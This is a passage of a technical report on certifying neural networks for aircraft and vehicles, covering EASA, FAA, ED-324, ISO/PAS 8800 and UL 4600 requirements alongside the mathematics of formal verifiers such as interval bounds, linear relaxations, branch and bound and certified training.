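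NPA 2025-07 proposes a generic framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to build the framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still "moving toward domain-specific requirements" in September 2026. That month, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 but no second notice when it described its recent work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

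### The draft industry standard

Regulators usually prefer to point to an industry standard for the details, as they do with DO-178C. The equivalent for machine learning has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983, because EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International, a US-based engineering society, are writing it together. Their joint committee, WG-114/G-34, was formed in 2019 and includes companies, authorities and universities.

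The standard's basic unit is the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) defined it, in slides for an August 2025 FAA meeting, as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent can contain several pieces of hardware and software or be part of a single piece. The existing standards continue to apply outside the constituent.

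This boundary is wider than the one a verifier normally works with. The constituent includes any software that crops a camera image, shrinks it or adjusts its brightness before it reaches the network. A proof about the network alone does not cover these steps, so the applicant would have to show separately that the steps cannot turn an acceptable image into an input outside the proved region.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft requires the applicant to confirm that the data sets, the descriptions of the data processing and the trained model all meet their requirements, and to look for errors introduced along the way. Before applying the ordinary software and hardware standards, the applicant must also ensure that the model keeps its performance when engineers map it onto the real system. The draft places this check above the level of individual software and hardware items because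 no single item can show whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one. The check has a similar purpose to EASA's IMP-06.

The outline of draft ED-324 does not mention formal methods. The full draft went to people who registered for EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and the public descriptions don't make clear whether an applicant could use a verifier's proof in place of tests. Conventional airborne software has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, but it was not written with neural networks in mind.

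The committee's general philosophy may be a better clue. Its slides describe a performance-based approach in which "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". An applicant can show that a network stays within an accepted error rate by testing it on enough representative data. A verifier instead checks whether any failure exists in a given region, so a standard built around thresholds needs a way to use that result. For example, it could set a minimum share of regions for which the verifier must return "proved".

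The August 2025 draft of the first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in operation. It leaves out information security and human factors, and it applies only up to level C. The committee plans to add techniques such as reinforcement learning in a second issue.

Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, after a second ballot in March. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting information and use cases was mid-2027.

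The delay is a problem for EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its rulemaking under the AI Act. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to serve both aircraft and air traffic management, covers machine learning constituents from end to end, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not published a counterpart to EASA's list of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. The FAA wants to use existing aviation processes unless they are clearly insufficient, start with narrow, low-criticality applications, and rely on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and will begin with learned AI.

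In practice, an applicant proposes a project and settles the new questions with the regulator in an issue paper, which records an agreed way of showing compliance. The FAA has done this for a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. This approach lets both sides discuss evidence about a real network instead of an imagined one, but other companies can't be sure that the same evidence would be enough for them.

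In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on them and show that the deployed system meets those requirements:

- **Precision** is how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour** includes what the model does within its ODD, which is intended, and what it does outside, which is not.
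- **Expected error** is a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- **Level of confidence** is a statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation is.
- **Sensitivity** is the change in the output when something disturbs the input.
- **Data completeness** means that the data cover all the valid values of the input.

A verifier could provide direct evidence only for sensitivity, by proving a limit on how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount. It could also help with behaviour if the applicant can write the intended behaviour as a condition on the outputs, as the engineers did for ACAS Xu. The other four are about data and statistics.

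The FAA objects to ED-324 mainly because it emphasises the development process over evaluating the deployed artefact. On this view, a company could follow every step, keep excellent records of its data and training, and still produce a network that behaves badly. The objection is reasonable, but conventional standards such as DO-178C also rely heavily on process, because nobody can test a complex program on every input. EASA's objectives cover both the process and the artefact, since an applicant has to document the training and then verify the inference model.

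If the FAA's view prevails, verifiers will probably become more useful in certification, because a proof about a finished network holds regardless of how the developers trained it. However, the proof would have to cover the network on the aircraft, since that is what the FAA wants to evaluate.

### Why levels A and B are excluded for now

A neural network cannot currently reach the highest assurance levels under either EASA's guidance or the draft standard. Levels A to D apply to aircraft. Software for air traffic management has separate scales, called SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the strictest.

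| Source | Aircraft | Air traffic management |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 2, supervised learning | Up to level C | Up to SWAL 3 or AL 4 |
| EASA Issue 2, unsupervised learning | Level D only | SWAL 4 or AL 5 only |
| ED-324/ARP6983, August 2025 draft | Up to level C | Up to SWAL 2 or AL 3 |

For air traffic management, the draft standard goes one grade higher than EASA said it would accept in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's roadmap has no fixed ceiling, but its advice to start with functions such as level D advisories has much the same effect as a ceiling in the short term.

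EASA's two reasons are that there is still little operational experience with its guidance and that, for the highest levels, some means of compliance for "a number of challenging objectives" are not yet available. It doesn't list these objectives for supervised learning. Generalisation bounds are probably among them, since EASA cites them as a reason for its stricter limit on unsupervised learning. Robustness may be another, since EASA says formal methods appear limited to local evaluations.

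The standards committee says its ceiling guards against "novelty uncertainties". Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee's members, who include regulators, have not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. The rules also seem likely to include this ceiling. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its regulatory framework deliberately sets boundaries, for example by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems".

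An applicant can't easily design around the ceiling. EASA doesn't allow the assurance level to be reduced for items within an AI/ML constituent, and Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a network must fully meet its assigned level even when it is a small part of a larger system.

The exclusion is reasonable as a safety measure, but it keeps neural networks out of the functions where proof would be most valuable. For large aeroplanes, regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. At levels C and D, failures have less severe consequences and an applicant can make a reasonable case with good data and extensive tests, so a verifier is useful but not essential.

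EASA says that it will revisit the limit once people have gained experience with AI techniques. But regulators will not necessarily learn how to assess a proof from experience at level C, because applicants there have little reason to submit one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance and certification. Regulators could start on one of these advances now by inviting applicants at level C to submit a verifier's results alongside their tests, since a mistake in assessing the results would do less harm there than at level A.

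## What do automotive safety standards ask?

The car industry has had a published specification for AI safety since December 2024, while aviation's joint standard is still a draft. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends two older ISO standards, ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that are dangerous even when nothing in them is broken. A separate American standard, UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision.

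### Danger without a fault

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability by the driver (C0 to C3). A table converts the ratings into an assurance level from ASIL A to ASIL D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM ("quality management") and carries no ASIL requirements.

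ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It is used to identify functional insufficiencies, which are things a system can't do well enough, and the conditions that trigger them. A sensor that fails to detect an obstacle in certain light is a typical case.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give an example in which the two standards lead to different conclusions. A car that offers hands-off driving on motorways is on a similar road nearby, but its perception system places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something. The ratings are S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which add up to 6, so the function is rated QM under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

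Most perception errors occur without a malfunction. A network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat is usually running as built, so engineers have no fault to find. Nor can they prove that the network recognizes pedestrians correctly, because they have no formal rule for what counts as one. ISO 21448 instead has developers decide how much risk is acceptable and break it down into testable targets. For example, they might require the system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

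The target in the Qualcomm example is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. A test fleet could feasibly demonstrate this with 95% confidence by driving about three million kilometres without an event. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures would take about three billion flight hours to demonstrate. The case for replacing testing with proof is therefore weaker for cars, at least for targets of this size. A verifier also can't show directly that a car meets such a target, because its results are not rates.

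*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) found some overlap between verification research and the methods recommended in the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. It matched the analysis of triggering events with research on robustness, and the analysis of boundary values with research on safety properties. The second match is loose, since boundary value analysis tests points at the edges of a range, while a proof of a safety property covers the whole range.

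### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

The full text of ISO/PAS 8800 costs 227 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the introduction and the table of contents. A free guide, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), restates many of the requirements, but not all, and applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs. Richard Hawkins of the University of York wrote it for the British standards body BSI.

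The introduction says it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology is changing quickly. ISO therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument (much the same as a safety case) for each project. The scope statement adds that the document doesn't go into the details of particular AI methods such as deep neural networks, so a minimum perturbation radius would be out of place in it.

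ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model and to the AI system around it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) that an ordinary program that prepares the input stays under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system. For a pedestrian detector, a proof about the network would therefore fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while the software that crops and resizes the camera image would fall under ISO 26262.

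The safety lifecycle begins with the vehicle. Engineers analyse its hazards under the two older standards and allocate safety requirements to the AI system. The AI team refines these requirements, chooses a design, gathers data and trains the model. It then verifies the AI system against these requirements and validates it in the vehicle. Monitoring continues after the car goes on sale, and according to Abbaspour and colleagues, a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation.

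Retraining also invalidates earlier proofs because it changes the weights. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) make this point about developers who fine-tune a general-purpose model for driving. A manufacturer that updates its detector every few months would have to run the verifier again each time.

The lifecycle also includes feedback to the vehicle team. Hawkins lists a requirement that developers "shall" tell this team if the AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of the input space. The team can then restrict the conditions in which the car may drive itself, or add a different kind of sensor. Engineers could use the same process when the answer is "unknown", by reporting the undecided regions as places where nobody has shown that the requirement holds, so that the vehicle team can compensate for them. The public clauses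 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 give engineers no way to act on that answer.

### From missed signs to a threshold

Hawkins's stop-sign example shows how a requirement on a vehicle becomes a requirement on a network. Safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of signs it will encounter over that distance to work out an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they also decide how many detections the car needs and how close it can get before it has to brake. The network must therefore detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

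The AI team translates these figures into measures that it can use in training. The network has to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. A robustness requirement then demands the same score across a range of conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
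| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Sign obscured | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Hawkins calls for data on every viable combination out of 1,728, which is more demanding than the pairwise coverage EASA suggests for aircraft. But "robustness" here means keeping a good average score in bad weather, so a network can meet the requirement and still miss some signs. Local robustness allows no exceptions, but it covers only a tiny region of inputs.

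One requirement that Abbaspour and colleagues derive combines the two ideas. Their module, which checks whether a car is inside its permitted area, must lose less than 1% of its accuracy under GPS errors of up to 5 metres, noisy camera frames, and light to moderate rain or fog. A verifier could handle the GPS error easily, because it is an interval for each coordinate. But someone would have to define "moderate fog" with a formula before a verifier could handle it, as in aviation.

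Thresholds like these are easy to get wrong. Abbaspour and colleagues also require 99% of classifications to be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the module classifies five times a second, as their example suggests, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of those to be false, while the second condition allows only one. They offer the list of requirements only as a proof of concept, but a real project would have to resolve this conflict before it could define a pass.

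*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which do the driving but can prompt a human to take over. If so, a manufacturer may have excellent evidence about its network but no agreed error rate to compare it with.

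### Where formal methods fit in

The verification requirements that Hawkins restates mostly concern testing. Developers must test the AI components that can run on their own, then the integrated system. They derive test cases by established methods from ISO 26262, such as analysing boundary values and guessing where errors are likely, and each test case needs pass/fail criteria. Under a more general requirement, developers must provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and confidence that it has no unintended functionality. A verifier's proof could count towards this, since the wording doesn't limit the evidence to tests.

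No heading in the published edition of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions formal methods. Clause 12 has sections on testing AI components, methods for testing them, and virtual versus physical testing. The annexes cover measures such as robust learning and monitoring changes in the environment. The introduction refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which has a clause on formal methods, for additional guidance. But that report is not binding, and the introduction doesn't mention ISO/IEC 24029-2. So formal methods appear to be optional in ISO/PAS 8800, though checking whether clause 12 recommends them or lists them among its techniques would require the paid text.

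Hawkins does use a formal tool in his example. Fog is a particular problem for the car's camera, so he applies DeepCert, a method by Paterson and colleagues that provides "test and formal verification evidence". He reports that the chosen network keeps its mean average precision at 0.9 or above until the haze level reaches 0.5.

A simple way to model haze is to blend the image $x^*$ with a uniform grey $c$:

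$$x_h = (1-h)\,x^* + h\,c, \qquad 0 \le h \le 0.5.$$

This set is convenient for a verifier because a single number $h$ describes all of it. A proof would show that the network still finds the sign in this image at every haze level up to 0.5, including levels that nobody tested. Mean average precision, however, is an average over a set of images, so a score of 0.9 at a few haze levels is a test result. It would become a formal result only if a verifier had covered all the levels in between, for enough of the images to guarantee the score. Hawkins doesn't separate the tests from the proofs, and an assessor would need him to.

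Other researchers doubt that formal methods can help much here. Skoglund and colleagues state that, for most AI systems, formal methods cannot determine whether the model meets its safety requirements. They recommend a mix of tests instead, including statistical testing and searches guided by the model's gradients. Ullrich and colleagues write that formal proofs of safety "cannot be expected at this stage" for the complex systems used in automated driving.

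The second statement is fair, but the first is too broad. Skoglund and colleagues' own case study is a network that estimates the charge of a car battery, and they are particularly worried that it will underestimate the charge. An engineer could specify that, for a given range of voltages, temperatures and currents, the estimate must not fall below a stated value. This is much closer to the ACAS Xu rules than to pedestrian detection. They tested the network by injecting faults into its inputs, which checks only a sample of the range. They also propose a simple non-AI monitor that can block dangerous outputs, which may well be an easier way to get the same protection.

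Simon Burton, who according to AcademicJobs led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, concludes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) that assurance for machine learning "will require statistical arguments" about the remaining failure rates. The emphasis on testing in clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 is consistent with this view. The paper also proposed that the coming standards refer to a causal model of safety, and ISO/PAS 8800 now contains a causal model of how insufficiencies arise.

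### UL 4600

UL 4600 would apply to a pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, but not to one in a car whose driver has to watch the road. The current third edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks to the scope (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

The standard requires a safety case and provides criteria for judging whether the case is acceptable. According to Underwriters Laboratories' description, the first edition requires a few specific items, such as a hazard log, but does not prescribe an overall design process or a particular method for producing most of the documents.

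Prompts limit this freedom by listing matters for the developer to address in the safety case. The scope text in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes these lists as non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add whatever else is relevant to their vehicle and its operating conditions. The text also describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a company could answer every prompt and still have an inadequate safety case.

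UL's summaries describe only in general terms how this applies to neural networks. *Intent and key principles* mentions the reliability of the hardware and software needed for machine learning, and UL's announcement of the first edition (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020) lists testing, tool qualification, autonomy validation and data integrity among the topics. The summaries don't specify how robust a network has to be, whether a proof can replace tests, or how much each kind of evidence covers.

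A standard that leaves most methods open is unlikely to require or forbid a verifier. A developer who used a proof would have to argue that it supports a particular claim, and an assessor could ask how the developer chose the images and the radius. Since tool qualification is one of the topics, the assessor could presumably also ask why anyone should trust the verifier. ISO/PAS 8800 has its own clause on confidence in the tools used to develop AI.

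### Newer documents

ISO still lists the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as current. The main addition since then is ISO/TS 5083:2025. According to the engineering company LHPES, it succeeds an earlier report, ISO/TR 4804, and covers the safety case for a complete automated driving system. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems, so a manufacturer would use the two together. ISO and IEC have also been working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification meant to follow TR 5469, their general report on functional safety and AI.

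### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a driverless taxi travels at up to 50 km/h in a city and relies on a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 23 metres to stop from top speed. Its engineers adapt Hawkins's requirement so that the network must detect a pedestrian in the taxi's path in 95% of frames from 40 metres away. At 30 frames a second, the camera captures about 36 frames before it is too late to stop.

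A pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the chance of missing ten given frames in a row is higher than the roughly one in ten trillion it would be if the misses were independent. The engineers therefore have to find out which people and conditions cause long runs of misses, and ISO 21448 is the standard for that. ISO 26262 covers the possibility that a failing memory chip corrupts the network's weights. With ratings of S3, E4 and C3, that hazard would be at level D.

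A verifier needs a more precise statement. Take a recorded frame $x^*$ with a pedestrian in the box $b^*$. The network returns boxes $b_i(x)$ with scores $s_i(x)$, and the specification could be that for every $x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x^*$ there is some $i$ for which

$$s_i(x) \ge t \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{IoU}(b_i(x), b^*) \ge 0.5.$$

Here $t$ is the score at which the taxi treats a box as a pedestrian. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This property is harder to prove than a comparison of class scores because the boxes can move as the pixels change and IoU involves division.

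Even a complete set of such proofs would help with only some of what the standards ask:

| Demand on the detector | What a robustness proof could contribute |
|---|---|
| Camera noise must not make a detected pedestrian disappear | Direct evidence, for each frame and radius proved |
| Light haze must not do so either | Evidence, if the assessor accepts the formula for haze |
| The reported position must be accurate | A limit on how far noise can move the box |
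| The network must detect pedestrians in 95% of frames | None, because this needs a representative sample of real driving |
| The training data must represent the people and streets the taxi will meet | None |
| A hardware failure must not cause a crash | None, because the proof assumes that the hardware works |
| The manufacturer must monitor safety after release | None |

The proofs also depend on which frames the engineers recorded. If nobody recorded a wheelchair user crossing at dusk, no proof will cover that case. Ibanez-Guzman (2022) counted 131,071 scenarios for a single crossing with up to four cars, four pedestrians and four bicycles, assuming constant speeds and ignoring the weather and the road surface.

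If the specification required only that the output not change, a verifier could return "proved" for a frame in which the network consistently misses the pedestrian. The specification above avoids this by comparing the output with the true box $b^*$, which a person must first draw correctly.

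## Why do fast verifiers leave true properties unproved?

A fast verifier checks the specification on a set that contains all the network's possible outputs but is easier to describe than the exact set. If some outputs in the larger set break the specification, the verifier has to return "unknown", because the network may never produce them. A true property can go unproved this way with as few as two ReLUs.

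### A worked example

Suppose the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2.5 - a - b.$$

The specification that $y$ stays above zero is true. The sum $a + b$ always equals the largest of $0$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_1$. None of these can exceed 2, so the lowest possible value of $y$ is 0.5.

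Interval bound propagation, the proof method that needs the least computation, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 2. The lowest $y$ that fits these limits is $2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$, which is inconclusive. This bound is too low because $a$ and $b$ cannot both be 2 for the same input, since $a$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and $b$ only when $x_2 = -1$. Separate intervals for $a$ and $b$ leave out their shared dependence on $x_2$.

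A linear relaxation keeps some of that information. If the input $z$ to a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the graph of the ReLU is a line with a bend at zero. The relaxation replaces this bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper side of the triangle is $a \le z/2 + 1$. For the two ReLUs in the example this gives

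$$a + b \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

Now $x_2$ cancels, and the lower limit on $y$ improves from −1.5 to −0.5, which is still inconclusive. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the triangles allow $a = b = 1.5$, while the real network gives $a = b = 1$.

In a deeper network, bound propagation with linear limits works backwards from the output. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The verifier writes the output as a linear expression in the last layer's values, replaces those values with linear limits in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. To reduce the computation, many verifiers use just one lower line for each ReLU instead of the triangle's two.

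### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the error by splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input. Once the sign is fixed, the ReLU is linear and the triangle is no longer necessary. In the example, the verifier splits first on $x_1 + x_2$:

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | Lower limit on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | 0 | at most 2 | 0.5, proved |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | at most $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | −0.5, split again |
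| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 0.5, proved |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5, proved |

Three cases cover all the inputs, and the specification holds in each. In the last case, $a + b = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. Interval bounds would fail here even though both ReLUs are now decided, because they would again allow $a = b = 2$.

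Two undecided ReLUs can need up to four cases, and $n$ of them can need up to $2^n$. ReLUs whose input cannot change sign within the region don't count towards $n$. With a small perturbation radius, most ReLUs may be decided from the start, but a larger radius leaves more undecided, and each extra one can double the work. If a verifier runs out of time with even one case unproved, it has to return "unknown".

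### Exact solvers

Another approach is to give the network's equations to a general-purpose solver, which here would search for an input with $y \le 0$. If no such input exists, the specification is true.

Mixed-integer programming describes each undecided ReLU with an extra variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le z - l(1 - \delta), \qquad a \le u\,\delta.$$

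If $\delta = 1$, these constraints force $a = z$, and if $\delta = 0$, they force $a = 0$. If $\delta$ could be any number between 0 and 1, the constraints would allow exactly the triangle from the linear relaxation. Mixed-integer solvers typically start with that easier problem and then branch on the values of $\delta$, so they are much like branch and bound.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. A simple encoding turns each ReLU into an either/or statement, and the solver may have to go through all $2^n$ combinations for $n$ ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided much of this search by letting the solver violate the ReLU equations temporarily. It repairs the violated equations one at a time and splits a ReLU into two cases only occasionally. It proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs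 each, at a time when other dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units.

### Why no exact method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the argument and repaired them.

The first half shows that someone who has found a counterexample can give evidence that others can check quickly. Katz and colleagues had used the input as the evidence, but they had not shown that its real numbers could be written down in a reasonable amount of space. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Once the pattern is known, only linear arithmetic remains, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Verification therefore also takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

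The other half shows that a verifier could solve 3SAT, a classic hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Small groups of units act as NOT, OR and AND, so a network can evaluate the formula. The network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, though, and the construction needs them to be exactly 0 or 1. The part that was meant to ensure this let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

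$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on 3SAT and on every other problem in NP, and nobody knows a method that is.

Restricting the problem to simple networks doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and an extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), showed that it stays hard when every unit is a ReLU. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, considered networks with few inputs. A network with $d$ inputs and $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of at most $n$ ReLUs has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear pieces, and a brute-force method can check them one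 by one. They proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can do essentially better in the worst case. For a network shaped like those of ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ is about $10^{51}$.

These are worst-case results, and Reluplex did finish on many ACAS Xu problems. But a standard that required a definite answer for every network and region would require more than any known tool can guarantee.

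### How tight a relaxation can be

Exact methods can take too long. In 2019, Salman and colleagues tested whether better relaxations would make most of the splitting unnecessary. They solved the best possible relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, given only the limits on its input, and used more than 22 CPU-years on the experiments. This relaxation was only slightly better than faster ones. The smallest radius at which an attack found a counterexample was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius they could prove safe. Between those two radii, a verifier that relied on this relaxation alone would have to return "unknown". They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

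A relaxation can get past this barrier by using more information about each ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats ReLUs one at a time, but uses the weighted sum that feeds each one and the limits on every term in that sum. This is enough to prove the worked example without splitting. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $a$ is at most $1 + x_2$ and $b$ is at most $1 - x_2$. Adding these bounds gives $a + b \le 2$, so $y \ge 0.5$.

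A verifier can also relax several ReLUs jointly, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that no fixed relaxation of this kind gives exact limits for every network, however many ReLUs it considers together. In their example, the first layer of ReLUs can output (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$ from the first layer's output $(u_1, u_2)$. The network's true minimum output is 1. A convex set that contains two points also contains the straight line between them, so any convex relaxation of the first layer includes (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. Mao and colleagues also proved that the error can be arbitrarily large on other networks. Analysing several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation spans the whole network, which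 takes far too much computation for a large one.

Splitting is therefore hard to avoid, but a tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues give an example in which a joint relaxation needs exponentially fewer cases than a common single-ReLU method.

Current verifiers use several methods to reduce the number of cases. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to get the best result and adds cutting planes, according to its developers in Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that rules out some impossible outputs but no real ones, such as $a + b \le 2$ in the worked example. A 2025 addition, Clip-and-Verify, discards the parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and recomputes tighter limits for the rest. It cut total running time by more than half on one set of control problems. NeuralSAT,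 another verifier, uses a technique from logic solvers that learns from contradictions to avoid repeating the same failed search.

All these methods postpone the point at which a verifier has to give up. None of them removes it.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also change the network. Certified training puts a fast verifier inside the training process, so that the network learns weights for which the verifier's limits are tight. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes a method that minimises a weighted sum,

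$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$, is an upper limit on the network's worst error in the region, computed from interval bounds. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, is the error on the worst input an attack finds. Giving more weight to the first term makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

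Surprisingly, interval bounds work better for training than tighter relaxations do. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their smoothness, because small changes in the weights change the bounds gradually and so give training a clearer direction.

The best recent methods start from a "teacher", a network trained only to resist attacks, and train a second network to imitate it while keeping the interval bounds tight. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report these results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small colour photographs:

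| Data set and radius | Teacher's accuracy | Accuracy after certified training | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust for any of the teachers. Certified training makes a large share of the images provable, but it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 percentage points at the smaller radius and 20 points at the larger one. The drop is even larger compared with ordinary training, which reaches well over 90% on CIFAR-10 but gives little protection against attacks. At 8/255, SortNet, a specialised architecture without ReLUs, does better, with 40.39% of images provable.

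Published figures in this field are probably a little optimistic. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* found that researchers commonly choose training settings using the same images they report results on. With settings chosen on separate images, the paper's own CIFAR-10 results got worse for every method. The paper also found only marginal progress at larger radii since researchers first trained networks with interval bounds.

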